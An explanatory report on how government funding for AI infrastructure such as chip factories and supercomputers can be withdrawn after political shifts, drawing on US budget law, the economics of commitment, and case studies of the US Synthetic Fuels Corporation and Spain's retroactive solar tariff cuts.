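# What happens to government-backed AI infrastructure when political support collapses

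## How governments fund infrastructure and how they can stop

Government-backed AI infrastructure means the buildings and machines used to develop and run artificial intelligence that a government pays for, lends its credit to, or favors with tax relief. Chip factories are the most expensive part, and an advanced one can cost more than $10 billion. Governments also buy supercomputers and run programs that share computing time among many laboratories. Both supply public compute, which is computing capacity that a government pays for and offers to researchers, public bodies or small firms free or below the market price. Private data centers, where companies train and run AI models, rarely receive direct government payments and instead receive exemptions from sales or property tax, or a lease on public land.

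Government-backed AI infrastructure projects take years to build, often longer than the government that backed them stays in office. How easily a hostile successor can pull out depends heavily on the form of the support.

### The forms of support

The simplest form of funding is a yearly grant. An agency agrees to support, say, a university computing center for five years, but it pays one year at a time, and each later payment depends on the legislature providing the money. A hostile successor government can stop the payments by leaving the program out of the next budget. It can also end the grant in the middle of a year by sending a letter.

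A milestone award pays in installments as the recipient completes agreed stages of a project, such as finishing a factory's shell or installing the first production line. The company spends first and collects afterwards, so during construction it has a partly finished building while the government still holds part of the award. Cancelling the award would normally be a breach of contract, unless the agreement has a termination for convenience clause, which lets the government end it without the recipient being at fault. But a new government may not need to cancel, because officials can take a long time to decide whether a stage is complete or ask for new terms before the next payment. Companies with US chip awards were in this position when the government changed in 2025.

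With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay a lender if the borrower defaults, and pays nothing at signing. Guarantees are among the more durable forms of support, because a government that disowned one would break its promise to a bank that had already lent, and other banks could become less willing to rely on its guarantees. A later government can still refuse to sign new guarantees, and if a loan is paid out in stages, it can withhold the remaining payments when the borrower has missed a condition.

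A guaranteed price pays out more slowly than any other form of government funding. The government promises a plant a fixed price for each unit it sells, often for 15 years or more. The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation offered price guarantees for substitute fuels in the 1980s, and Spain promised solar generators a feed-in tariff, a fixed price per unit of electricity. Lowering a price set in a contract is a breach, but a later government can lower a price set by law or decree by issuing a new law or decree, and can apply it to plants that investors have already built. Spain made several of these retroactive cuts.

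A tax break lets a company keep money that it would otherwise owe when it buys servers or files a return. The legislature does not vote on it every year, so a successor government generally needs a new law to remove it. But many tax breaks have an end date, so a successor can simply let them lapse, and some require an official to certify each project, which the official can refuse to do.

With an equity stake, the government receives shares in a company in return for funding. It pays once, so a later government has no remaining payments to stop, though it can sell the shares or refuse to buy more. The company's concern is that one of its owners is now whichever government is in power.

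The last arrangement is public ownership, in which the government buys a supercomputer and houses it at a laboratory or university. A successor government can cancel the purchase with an announcement if the supply contract hasn't been signed. If it cancels later, it owes the supplier whatever the contract provides. A finished machine still needs electricity and staff, which are usually paid for from a yearly budget, so a successor can stop it running by cutting that budget, without formally deciding to close it. The researchers who planned to use the machine usually have no contract and no grounds to sue.

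Yearly renewal and payment by milestone protect the public from paying for projects that fail, but they are also the forms of funding that are easiest for a later government to stop if it opposes the project.

### One US dollar, from Congress to the recipient

After a law creates a federal program, the program still needs an appropriation, a law that lets an agency spend up to a stated sum for a stated purpose, usually within a fixed period. Congress can cancel the unspent money by passing another law, called a rescission. A rescission is a public way to stop funding, but also the hardest, because it needs votes in both houses.

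The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then apportions the money, releasing it to the agency in portions by quarter or by project. According to the *Budget Glossary* (2005) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, these portions cap what the agency may commit. OMB can therefore hold up a program without any change to the law that funds it.

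The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits this power. The president may propose a rescission and withhold the money for up to 45 days of congressional session, but if Congress does not pass it, the money must become available again, according to GAO's glossary. The dispute is over pocket rescissions, which are proposed so late that the money expires first. In 2025 President Trump used one to block $4.9 billion of foreign aid, the first in nearly 50 years. *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (Freking, 2026) reports that he tried it on domestic programs in September 2026, with five days left in the fiscal year and the House away until after the November election. The targets were immigrant services and diversity programs, not computing, but the method would work on any appropriation close to expiring.

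GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), which reviews the September proposals, concludes that pocket rescissions are illegal because the Act lets a president delay money but not withhold it until it expires. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* sets out OMB's response that Congress expressly barred withholding past the end of a year for deferrals (temporary delays) but not for rescissions. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. In September 2025 it let the foreign aid freeze stand for the time being, but cautioned that this was only a "preliminary view", CBS News reported. A commentary on SCOTUSblog noted that the money expired days later anyway, so a provisional order may have been enough to end the funding. The president's authority over foreign affairs weighed heavily in that order, so recipients of domestic money have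 a somewhat better argument.

If OMB releases the dollar, the agency can obligate it by signing a grant or contract, which is a legally binding commitment to pay. The Antideficiency Act bars departments from contracting for future payments beyond their appropriations, according to a budget glossary from the US Geological Survey (USGS). As a result, many "ten-year" federal programs have money for only one year, and the other nine are planned but not funded.

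An obligation is firmer than an appropriation, but an agency can still end it by letter. The government-wide grant rules allow an agency, where the law permits, to terminate an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration has terminated awards worth billions of dollars, often on this ground. Twenty-three states sued, and on July 17, 2026, Judge Indira Talwani barred the administration from relying on the clause for such cuts, partly because the Constitution requires the government to state the conditions on its grants unambiguously (Casey, *Federal judge bars Trump administration from using obscure clause*, 2026).

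OMB had already proposed a wider clause by then. Its May 2026 draft would let an agency end an award whenever the agency decides that doing so is in its interest. The law firm Wiley notes in *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion* that OMB deliberately modeled this on termination for convenience in procurement contracts, and that the draft adds a power to suspend awards for up to 90 days. Congress has barred OMB from finishing the rule before December 11, 2026.

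The last step is disbursement, the actual payment, which can come years after the obligation. A recipient typically spends its own money and then claims it back, so if an agency pauses payments, the recipient is left waiting for reimbursement. Once the recipient has been paid, the government can recover the money only through a clawback, which generally requires showing that the recipient broke the terms. News reports also use the term for money that has not been paid out, such as the foreign aid that the administration wanted to "claw back" in 2025.

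A recipient whose funding is cut off may also struggle to recover it in court. Bagenstos (2026), in *The Crisis of Appropriations Law*, explains that judges have long left spending disputes to the annual budget process, assuming Congress would punish an agency that ignored its wishes. Lower courts have begun to intervene, but the Supreme Court has mostly tried to divert the cases to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money for a broken agreement but generally cannot order an agency to keep a project going. Compensation may come too late to save a half-built computing center whose staff have left.

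### Why a long promise is hard to believe

Even if the legal path were clear and the government signed a generous long-term deal, investors would still have a reason to doubt that the government would honor it. Economists call this the commitment problem. *Fragile Commitments and the Regulatory Process* (Blackmon and Zeckhauser, 1992) analyzes it for electric utilities, where a regulator sets the price after the company has built the plant.

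Say the plant costs K to build and c for each unit it produces, and that it sells Q units at price p. The company's profit is pQ − cQ − K. It will build only if it expects p to be at least c + K/Q, which covers the running cost of each unit and a share of the construction. Once the plant is built, K is spent whether or not the plant runs. If the plant has no scrap value, the company does better to keep running at any price above c than to close. A regulator under pressure from customers can therefore push the price down to about c, and the investors lose K. Investors can foresee this, so they do not build, and the customers get no plant. Blackmon and Zeckhauser conclude that even a regulator who cares only about consumers gains by being able to bind itself.

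The amount a plant's owner could lose to later government decisions is the plant's cost minus its scrap value. For a $1 billion plant worth $200 million as scrap, that is $800 million. Such losses occurred in the United States, where state regulators refused to let utilities charge customers for nuclear spending that the regulators judged imprudent. By 1987 the disallowed spending totaled $2–3 billion, with more expected.

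Spiller (2011), in *Transaction Cost Regulation*, calls this governmental opportunism and gives an older example from San Francisco. In 1895 the city raised its payment to the local water company to $5.00 per fire hydrant per month in return for bigger pipes and a longer network. From 1898, with the pipes in the ground, it cut the payment in steps to $1.75. Investors who expect such treatment stay away or ask for their reward up front. They also favor projects that pay back quickly and equipment they can use elsewhere. Asking for money up front can backfire. Argentina raised telephone prices far above international levels before privatizing its telephone companies, and the government later went back on parts of the license.

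In this literature, governments keep their commitments mostly because their institutions constrain them. Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in five countries and examined how political institutions affected the scope for what they call administrative expropriation. Spiller adds that investors are safer where power is divided and judges are independent. By that standard the United States should be comparatively safe for investors, but the division of powers protects them less as more of the budget becomes subject to late rescission proposals and termination letters, which need only the executive branch. In the formal model in *Providing Certainty* (2026), a government that wants irreversible investment does best to provide certainty about its future policy. The model assumes that the government can commit itself,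 which is what investors doubt.

Blackmon and Zeckhauser found that regulators have kept their commitments to investors mainly because they continue to need new investment. A city that wants more pipes next year has a reason to pay for last year's. This suggests that AI subsidies are vulnerable once political support collapses, because a government that regards the whole program as a mistake doesn't want more chip factories and so lacks this motive to honor old awards.

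### The theory that beneficiaries defend programs

By contrast, political scientists argue that a program changes the politics around it, because it creates people who depend on it and will organize to keep it. They call this policy feedback. Paul Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) used the idea to explain why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programs much less than they had hoped. People who stand to lose a benefit know it and are angry, while taxpayers who would each save a few dollars hardly notice. A chip factory's defenders would be its workers, its suppliers, the town around it and that town's representatives.

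The fight over the 2026 grant rule is a fair test of the theory, at least for grants. OMB's draft drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that 105 national organizations urged the House to keep the block on the rule in a stopgap funding bill, which passed 370 to 48 in the House and 90 to 6 in the Senate. The National Science Foundation removed from its own guidance the provisions that rested only on OMB's draft, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from a biologists' association that opposed the rule.

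Beneficiaries can win by large margins, but in this case they won only a delay of about three months. In early December another advocacy appeal, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warned that none of the pending funding bills would extend the delay. Awards could still be terminated under their existing terms throughout. The coalition was also unusually broad because the rule affected almost every university, charity and county that receives federal money. By contrast, a single supercomputer has no users before it opens and a few hundred or a few thousand afterward.

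Together, the two theories suggest that the dangerous period begins once the investor has sunk money into a project and lasts until the project has enough workers and users to defend it. For a chip factory, that can be several years.

### What the risk of cancellation costs

Suppose a government promises a company $100 million at the end of each year for ten years. At a discount rate of 5%, the payment due in year t is worth 100/1.05^t million dollars today, and the ten payments together are worth about $772 million. Suppose also that each year there is a 10% chance that the government permanently cancels the program before making that year's payment. The year-t payment then arrives with probability 0.9^t, so it is worth 100 × (0.9/1.05)^t million dollars today, and the total falls to about $472 million. The risk of cancellation alone reduces the promise's value today by 39%.

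A 10% yearly risk amounts to about one chance in three over a four-year presidential term. It has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 5% to nearly 17%. To make up for it, the government would have to promise about $164 million a year, so a government that people do not trust pays much more for the same factory. Paying the same $1 billion over five years reduces the loss to about 26% of its value. The constant 10% rate is a simplification, since real risk is concentrated around elections and budget deadlines.

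Delay does more harm to AI chips than to older kinds of infrastructure. A dam that opens a year late still generates electricity for about as many decades as planned, so at a 5% discount rate the delay reduces the value of its output by a little under 5%. Chips lose value even while unused, because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing from a batch of chips is worth 30% less each year and that the batch is obsolete five years after delivery. If a funding dispute keeps the chips unused for the first year, the owner loses about 38% of their discounted value. Delay before the purchase does less harm because the buyer can order a newer model, although the building's power supply and cooling may suit the old one.

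The short life of chips gives a private data center owner some bargaining power that a dam owner lacks. Blackmon and Zeckhauser recommended technologies that need small, repeated investments, because an investor who has to keep spending can stop when the other side breaks its commitments. A data center owner can decline to buy the next generation of chips, and can sell the current ones or ship them abroad where export rules allow. But the building and its grid connection stay where they are, as does nearly everything in a chip factory.

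## The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation, 1980–1986

In 1980 the US Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation (SFC), a publicly funded body that would help private companies make substitutes for oil and natural gas, mostly from coal and shale rock. To make this commitment hard for a later president to break, Congress barred the president from closing the corporation before September 30, 1992, but it shut in April 1986. By then the Department of Energy (DOE) had inherited a $2 billion coal gas plant in North Dakota, which still runs today under a different owner.

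### How an oil shock produced an $88 billion plan

The Iranian Revolution disrupted oil supplies in 1979, and prices jumped for the second time in about six years. Congress was already considering modest help for synthetic fuels. *Fueled by Crisis* (Breetz 2013), a dissertation on three US fuel programs that draws on presidential archives and about 90 interviews, reports that a House committee proposed $2 billion, the full House passed $3 billion, and a Senate committee began work on $5 billion. In July 1979, President Jimmy Carter proposed $88 billion. His staff and the Treasury had drafted the plan in a hurry, and the White House set a goal of 2.5 million barrels a day of oil substitutes by 1990.

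Breetz found that no powerful interest group had asked for a program on this scale. Oil companies opposed it and said they could reach the targets without the government. Environmental groups objected to the pollution and the water use. The coal industry gave reluctant support, mostly following members of Congress from coal states. Breetz attributes the size of the program to rivalry between the president and Congress, who each wanted to look decisive in a crisis. The theory that beneficiaries defend a program hardly applied to the SFC at the start, because it had very few beneficiaries.

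Carter signed the *Energy Security Act* on June 30, 1980, after the House had approved it amid doubts about using public money to start an industry, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Carter sparks synfuels drive*. The act set national goals of at least 500,000 barrels of synthetic fuel a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. It required the corporation to favor price guarantees, purchase agreements and loan guarantees. The corporation could make direct loans if those would not be enough, and enter joint ventures with private companies as a last resort.

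Several provisions protected the SFC from later presidents. Its seven directors served staggered terms of up to seven years, and the president could remove one only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. The full faith and credit of the United States backed all of the corporation's contracts. But Congress could repeal these protections with an ordinary law. A president who disliked the program might also be able to slow it down by leaving board seats empty, because decisions required a majority of all members. If that meant all seven seats, four directors had to agree.

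### The $20 billion and the $88 billion

The Act authorized $20 billion for the SFC at the start and let Congress add up to $68 billion later, for a possible total of $88 billion. To get the additional money, the SFC had to submit a detailed strategy and both houses had to pass a resolution approving it, but this process was never completed.

Even the $20 billion was a ceiling, because the Act subtracted up to $3 billion for synthetic fuel projects supported under defense production law and up to $2.208 billion for projects supported by DOE. If both programs used their full share, the SFC would have about $14.8 billion. Some accounts give $19 billion, the sum Congress set aside in a Treasury reserve in the fall of 1979, before the Act passed. Harry Perry described that reserve in a 1981 article in *Resources*, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future.

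None of these sums matched the targets. Hans Landsberg, a senior fellow at the same institute, estimated in *Resources* in 1986 that one plant producing 50,000 barrels a day would cost $3.5–4.5 billion. The 1987 target required ten such plants, at a cost of $35–45 billion, and the 1992 target required forty. Each plant would have occupied about a square mile and used about 7 million tons of coal a year. No company had yet built a plant of that size or tested the technology at that scale.

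### The collapse, step by step

Oil prices began to soften in mid-1982, and companies that had planned plants around rising prices withdrew. The corporation soon had few prospective projects left. An earlier article in *Resources* called the remaining candidates an odd lot. Only one would have made liquid fuel from coal, while four planned to use tar sands, which are far scarcer in the United States than coal or shale.

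The Heritage Foundation's *Salvaging the Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (1985), from a conservative think tank, explains that the companies left because oil price forecasts fell. Forecasters in the Carter years commonly expected oil to cost about $115 a barrel by 1990, so synthetic fuel that cost $92 to produce looked profitable. By 1985 many analysts expected less than $50. At $50, a plant with costs of $92 would lose $42 on every barrel. A price guarantee covering that gap would have cost about $770 million a year for a single 50,000-barrel plant, and about $7.7 billion a year for the ten plants in the 1987 target, which would have used up the SFC's $14.8 billion in less than two years.

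The corporation's management made things worse. Time described it as "mired in mismanagement", and Landsberg mentions repeated infighting over personalities and administration. Landsberg also thought the managers wrongly saw themselves as investment bankers judging applicants' creditworthiness, when the program needed people who could run experiments with new technology. Pay was another grievance. The 1980 Act had let the board request salaries above the top of the federal executive scale. When Congress abolished the corporation, it capped salaries at the fourth of that scale's five levels and barred the SFC from waiving its own rules on who qualified for pension and termination benefits.

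Congress first cut the corporation's funding in 1984, when budget deficits were growing and the corporation had little to show after four years. EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation* says that Congress rescinded $7.2 billion, while the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives $5.5 billion in *Synfuels* (1985). The larger figure fits the other evidence better. It would have reduced the corporation's $14.8 billion to $7.6 billion, close to the $7.5 billion that the League says remained in 1985, and it matches Landsberg's statement that Congress cut the corporation's authority by nearly half. Congress also dropped the production targets late in 1984.

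By June 1985 two of the seven board seats were vacant. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported on a bill that would have immediately dismissed the other five directors for "unreasonable and excessive personnel and administrative costs". The bill would have kept a much smaller program at DOE, with $500 million for synthetic fuel projects and price guarantees capped at 25% above the market price. Congress ended the program instead. Environmental groups and fiscal conservatives had formed an alliance against it, and LCV's *Synthetic Fossil Fuel Subsidies* (1985) records a House vote that the critics won 251 to 179.

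President Reagan signed a bill canceling the corporation's remaining funds in December 1985. A second law, dated April 7, 1986, barred new awards immediately and gave the corporation 120 days to wind up (U.S. Code, 2016). The corporation closed on April 18. The law left every binding award intact and made the Treasury responsible for them. Congress was still legislating on one of these contracts, for shale oil, in 1990, when it let the Treasury renegotiate the terms only if the changes cost the government nothing.

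The awards that survived included a price guarantee of up to $620 million for a plant that Dow was building in Louisiana to turn coal into gas. Another, of up to $120 million, went to Cool Water in California, which made gas from coal and burned it to generate electricity. Landsberg expected Dow to finish its plant in 1987, so any payments to Dow would have come after the SFC was abolished.

### Price and politics

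The projects disappeared because oil prices fell, and the corporation would have missed its targets under any president. Sponsors began leaving in 1982, two years before Congress made its first cut, and a friendlier Congress could have kept them only by paying subsidies on the scale worked out above.

Politics also explains why the corporation disappeared. The Republicans had opposed a large program during the 1980 campaign, and Perry noted in 1981 that some of Reagan's spokesmen were plainly hostile to it. Environmental groups would have opposed it at any oil price. The steepest fall in oil prices came in early 1986, after Reagan had signed the bill that canceled the funds. Cheap oil gave Congress a good reason to shrink the program, and the 1985 bill shows what a smaller version could have looked like. The decision to abolish it had more to do with deficits, the SFC's reputation and how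 few supporters it had.

The two causes also reinforced each other. If oil had reached $115, companies with half-built plants would probably have lobbied hard for the corporation, and its critics would have had a much weaker case.

Neither cause undid a signed contract. Cool Water and Dow kept their guarantees even though Congress had turned against the program. This is some evidence that a government will keep its promises even when it no longer wants new investment. Companies still negotiating lost out, because they had spent money preparing projects and had no agreement to enforce.

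### The Great Plains plant

The program's best-known project, the Great Plains plant near Beulah, North Dakota, got its main support from DOE under older legislation. The plant turns lignite, a low-grade coal, into gas that can go straight into an ordinary pipeline. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1989) gives the fullest account of the project. In January 1982 DOE guaranteed a loan to a partnership of five energy companies. The loan came from the Federal Financing Bank, part of the Treasury, so the government was both lender and guarantor. The partners borrowed about $1.54 billion, put in about $493 million of their own, and finished construction in December 1984.

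By then the expected revenue had fallen along with energy prices. The partners had applied to the SFC for help in 1984, and it tentatively offered up to $790 million in price guarantees, according to GAO's *Financial Status of the Great Plains Coal Gasification Project* (1985). A later version offered up to $720 million over ten years, on the condition that DOE restructure the payments on its guaranteed loan. DOE refused because oil and gas prices were too low for the plant to be economical even with the help, according to GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1985). On August 1, 1985, the partners defaulted and withdrew from the project.

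DOE honored its guarantee and paid the lender $1.64 billion, including interest. It also took over a working plant and kept the existing operator. Over the next three and a quarter years, the plant usually produced slightly more gas than it was designed to. Revenue exceeded operating expenses by about $110 million, not counting depreciation. The workforce shrank by about a third, from 1,353 employees and contractors to 923, partly because of layoffs in 1985 to lower operating costs.

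The plant could cover its costs because four pipeline companies had signed 25-year contracts to buy its gas under a formula that kept the price well above the market price. The contracts shifted part of the loss onto the pipeline companies, and probably onto their customers. The pipeline companies sued to get out of the contracts and lost. According to Dakota Gasification Company, which now owns the plant, its parent, Basin Electric Power Cooperative, told its members about the importance of the appeals court ruling in 1987 and decided that summer to study a bid for the plant.

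#### The sale

Basin Electric, a North Dakota cooperative that generates electricity for rural utilities, bought the plant and its coal mining interests on October 31, 1988, for $85 million in cash and a promise to DOE of a share of future gas revenue. The cash paid for the mining interests ($69.9 million) and a pipeline ($15.1 million), so DOE received only the revenue share for the gas plant itself. DOE also left the new owner $120 million of the project's cash for loans, pollution controls and working capital. That was $35 million more than Basin Electric paid in cash, although DOE could recover some of the loan fund later.

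DOE valued the deal at about $600 million, while GAO put it at about $203 million. The largest item in dispute was $300 million of tax credits for fuel production, which Basin Electric had agreed not to claim. GAO pointed out that a buyer who gives up a tax credit will offer less for the plant, so counting the waiver as extra income overstated the price. DOE had also counted $82 million of cash that already belonged to the government and left out $15 million it was giving the buyer.

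Whether the government should have sold the plant depends on which energy price forecast one believes. GAO's *Synthetic Fuels* (1988) estimated that if the government kept the plant, it would earn about $1.5 billion after operating expenses by 2009. Those earnings, if spread evenly over 22 years and discounted at 10%, would have been worth about $600 million in 1988, three times the value GAO put on Basin Electric's offer. But a year later GAO projected that the new owner would run out of cash in 1991 or 1992.

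#### What taxpayers lost and what survived

The new owner did not run out of cash. The Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. DOE, OTHERS AGREE TO SETTLE SYNGAS DISPUTE* describes a later settlement in which the pipeline companies exchanged their expensive contracts for market prices plus fixed payments worth about $360 million over seven years. Basin Electric also had a reason to keep the plant open, because it sold the plant electricity and stood to lose about $37 million a year if the plant closed. Policy feedback theory predicts this kind of commitment from a beneficiary, though here the committed beneficiary appeared only after the original sponsors had left.

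DOE had received $380 million in revenue sharing by February 2009 (DOE 2009). With the $85 million from the sale, it recovered about $465 million of the $1.64 billion it had paid out, a loss of about $1.2 billion. The true loss is larger because the money came back slowly. The last payment in that total, $57.2 million, arrived more than 22 years after DOE had paid off the loan, and at a 5% discount rate it was worth less than $20 million in 1986. Counting the waived tax credits as a gain to the Treasury would make the loss smaller, but GAO's objection to DOE's valuation applies here too. The original partners lost their $493 million of equity, apart from any tax benefits they kept.

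The plant is still running and can make 13 products, including fertilizer. Basin Electric reports $491 million of product revenue from it for 2025. It is still the only commercial-scale US plant that makes natural gas from coal with its type of gasifier. In the foreword to Basin Electric's *The New Synfuels Energy Pioneers*, Carter credited the plant's survival largely to the rural electric cooperatives.

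### The argument over the lesson

The Heritage Foundation argued in 1985 that government should leave commercial technology to private firms, and that the SFC's record proved it. But the corporation's rules made it hard to pick winners even if its managers could recognize them. A project qualified only if its sponsors could not get credit elsewhere, so any project that private lenders thought worth backing was ineligible. The common summary of the SFC as a failed attempt to pick winners leaves this out. The results were also mixed. Cool Water worked, while Great Plains worked technically but failed financially. A shale oil plant that Unocal built in Colorado, with a $400 million price guarantee from DOE, still had technical problems in 1986.

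One can also read the shutdown as a wise early exit. Congress had made nearly $15 billion available to the corporation, which committed only a small fraction of it. Price guarantees limited losses because companies received payments only for fuel they produced. The costly mistake was Great Plains, where the government had taken on the construction debt. Oil then stayed cheap for most of the next two decades, so a larger program would have paid heavy subsidies every year for unneeded fuel.

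Landsberg drew the opposite conclusion and warned that abolition "could prove unwise". The argument goes back to Perry, who proposed in 1981 that the program work as insurance. The government would pay for a few plants, each just large enough to prove a technology, and record their costs and performance. If the world oil market later collapsed, companies would already know how to build more. On this view the plants did not need to make a profit, because their purpose was to produce knowledge. Landsberg expected oil to become expensive again, and it eventually did, but much later than the insurance argument would have suggested. Great Plains and Cool Water kept producing gas and operating experience after the abolition, so some of the insurance remained.

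The two sides disagreed less than their conclusions suggest. Heritage also accepted that government might pay for basic research and small test plants, and it urged Washington to honor its existing commitments to investors. Landsberg and Heritage both criticized the production targets, while Perry had wanted the government to learn from demonstration plants before it paid for a large program. The strongest conclusion the case supports is that the targets were a mistake. They pushed the corporation toward very large plants and made barrels the measure of success, although the most the country could realistically get by 1987 was information.

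Diaz Anadon and Nemet, in *The US Synthetic Fuels Corporation* (2013), also treat the program as a policy that could not adapt when oil prices changed. Breetz argues that its goals were unachievable because politicians wrote them during a crisis, while competing with one another. *Why it is Difficult to Implement Industrial Policies* (1986), a study in a management journal, concludes that the United States is unlikely to sustain a long industrial program without a lasting crisis or a profound change in the market. The crisis that the synthetic fuels program depended on had mostly passed within about three years, roughly the time it took to build a single plant.

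Diaz Anadon and Nemet also argue that the program's reputation as a failure damaged support for later government work on energy technology. As early as 1986, Landsberg wrote that the idea of synthetic fuels had become tarnished and that the government seemed tempted to rule out any role in developing them. DOE kept a research and development program of about $50 million that year, and received $400 million over three years for cleaner ways of burning coal. It is hard to measure how much of the retreat was due to the SFC's reputation, because cheap oil would have weakened the case for energy research in the late 1980s even if the corporation had performed well.

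## Spain's solar tariff cuts and the claims that followed

Companies that had signed contracts with the Synthetic Fuels Corporation kept them after Congress abolished it, but Spain's solar investors had no such contracts and relied on a price set by a 2007 decree. Between 2010 and 2014, a Socialist government and its conservative successor cut that price for plants that were already running and then abolished it. Foreign investors brought more than 50 international claims worth over €10 billion in total, according to Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. Spain has lost about half of them, and in late 2026 it was still refusing to pay the awards.

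### The 2007 decree and the building boom

In May 2007, the government issued Royal Decree 661/2007. Solar plants of between 100 kilowatts and 10 megawatts would receive 41.75 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for their first 25 years and 33.40 cents after that, with both prices rising with inflation. Smaller plants got slightly more, and larger plants got about half as much. For plants over 100 kilowatts, the new rate was 82% higher than the old one, according to *9REN Holding S.à.r.l. v. The Kingdom of Spain* (2019), the award in a solar investor's case at ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration center.

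The later lawsuits depended on Article 44(3) of the decree. It provided for a review of the tariffs in 2010 and every four years after that, on the condition that revisions "shall not affect" plants that had started up before a cutoff date. It also guaranteed investors a "reasonable" return, measured against the cost of borrowing. Investors read the paragraph as a promise that their tariffs would not be cut. Spain later argued that it had promised only the reasonable return.

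The decree fixed the price but put no firm limit on how much solar capacity could receive it. The government wanted 371 MW. Once builders reached 85% of that, officials could set a closing date, but it had to be at least a year away. Builders reached that threshold in about four months, and the government announced that the tariff would end on September 29, 2008, which gave other builders a year to finish their plants. Capacity rose from a little over 100 MW in 2006 to 690 MW at the end of 2007 and well over 3,000 MW in 2008, when Spain reportedly accounted for half of the solar power installed worldwide.

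If plants run for the equivalent of 1,500 hours at full output a year and earn 41.75 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tariff costs roughly €230 million a year for 371 MW and €1.9 billion for 3,000 MW. Three days before the deadline, the government issued a decree setting lower tariffs and a yearly quota for later plants. Plants that met the deadline could still expect the old price for decades.

Banks had lent heavily because of the tariff. Spain's renewable energy plan projected that debt would cover nearly 80% of the investment, and some banks lent without any guarantee from the owners, relying only on the plant's income for repayment.

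### The tariff debt

Spain's electricity system was running up debts before the solar boom. The government set the regulated part of consumers' bills, which paid for power lines, renewable subsidies and other fixed costs. From 2000 it set these charges too low to cover the costs, and the system borrowed the difference, which consumers would repay through later bills. From 2006 to 2010, revenue from the charges rose 70%, while costs rose 140%. Subsidies for renewable power and for plants that produce both heat and electricity made up about 40% of the costs in 2010. Power lines made up another 40%, and about a tenth went to financing the earlier shortfalls.

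Then the financial crisis hit. Planners had expected energy demand to grow by about 4% a year, but according to Spain's energy secretary it grew by only 2% in total from 2005 to 2012, while generating capacity grew by 39%. There were more plants to pay for and hardly any more consumption to spread the cost over. By the end of 2013, according to the European Commission, the debt had reached €28.5 billion, almost 3% of the country's annual output.

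Solar subsidies didn't start this debt, but they added a large cost that nobody could reduce without breaking the terms of the 2007 decree. Governments usually keep such promises because they need more investment, but Spain lacked that motive because it already had about nine times as much solar power as it had planned for.

### The cuts in order

The first cuts came from the Socialist government that had issued the 2007 decree. In November 2010 it ended the tariff after a plant's 25th year, and it later moved this limit to the 30th. Because the loss was decades away, it barely reduced a plant's value. The second cut, on December 23, 2010, was more serious. The government capped the hours per year for which a plant could earn the tariff, and plants had to sell any output beyond the cap at the much lower market price. It also introduced a small grid-access charge of €0.50 per megawatt-hour.

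A conservative government took office at the end of 2011. On December 27, 2012, it put a 7% tax on the revenue of all electricity generators. Investors called this a disguised tariff cut. The government later adjusted payments to solar plants to offset the tax from August 2013 to October 2018, and again from March 2019 to July 2021, according to ICSID's *DCM Energy GmbH & Co. Solar 1 KG v. Kingdom of Spain* (2025). In February 2013, the government also removed food, energy and some tax changes from the inflation index used to update the tariff.

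On July 12, 2013, Spain abolished the tariff. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The PV Investors v. The Kingdom of Spain* (2020) describes the replacement. A plant would sell its electricity at the market price and receive a top-up, which officials would calculate so that a well-run "standard" plant earned a reasonable return. They defined that return as the average yield on Spain's ten-year bonds plus three percentage points, which came to 7.398% before tax. The government could revise the payment every six years. It did not publish the detailed figures until June 2014, so for 11 months owners received the old rates without knowing how much of the money they would keep.

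The formula covered a plant's whole life, including the years before 2013, which made the cut deeper. Suppose a plant cost €5.5 million and earned €560,000 a year after running costs in its first five years. Earning about €461,000 a year for 30 years would give its owner a return of 7.398%. Because the plant has already earned more than that, the formula allows only about €410,000 a year for the remaining 25 years. Investors' experts called this a clawback. The state recovered the earlier "excess" by paying owners less later, without requiring them to return any money.

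### One plant's yearly revenue

The size of the cuts can be calculated from an expert's example in ICSID's 9REN record, a 1 MW plant with fixed panels that produces 1,500 megawatt-hours a year. At the 2007 tariff of €417.50 per megawatt-hour, the plant would earn €626,250 a year.

The 2010 cap limited the tariff to the first 1,250 megawatt-hours, which bring in €521,875. The other 250 are sold on the market at an assumed €50 each, adding €12,500. The grid charge then reduces the total by €750 and the 7% tax by about €37,400. The investor's experts estimated that all the cuts together reduced the revenue of 9REN's plants by about 24%, and the final figure applies that percentage to this plant. It is approximate because the plant is an example and Spain's expert disputed the investor's calculations of its loss.

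| Rules in force | Yearly revenue of the 1 MW plant |
|---|---|
| 2007 decree | €626,000 |
| After the cap on hours (2010) | €534,000 |
| After the grid charge and the 7% tax (2013) | €496,000 |
| After the "reasonable return" (2014) | about €476,000 |

The plants kept running after losing a quarter of their revenue, but the value of the owners' shares fell much further because the banks had to be paid first. 9REN's experts estimated that its five main plants were worth just under €9 million to their owner in mid-2014, about 85% less than the €60 million they would have been worth under the old rules. The owners therefore bore the first losses from the retroactive cut, and the high borrowing that the government had counted on made those losses larger.

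### Who could sue, and where

Spanish owners could sue only in Spanish courts. By 2017 neither the Supreme Court nor the Constitutional Court had awarded them any compensation, according to pv magazine's *Spain loses its first renewable energy case in international courts* (2017). Silván and Manzanedo (2025), in *Investor-State Arbitration 2025*, write that courts dismissed domestic investors' claims entirely in virtually all cases. The courts reasoned that the law had promised a reasonable return and that no investor had a right to have the rules stay the same.

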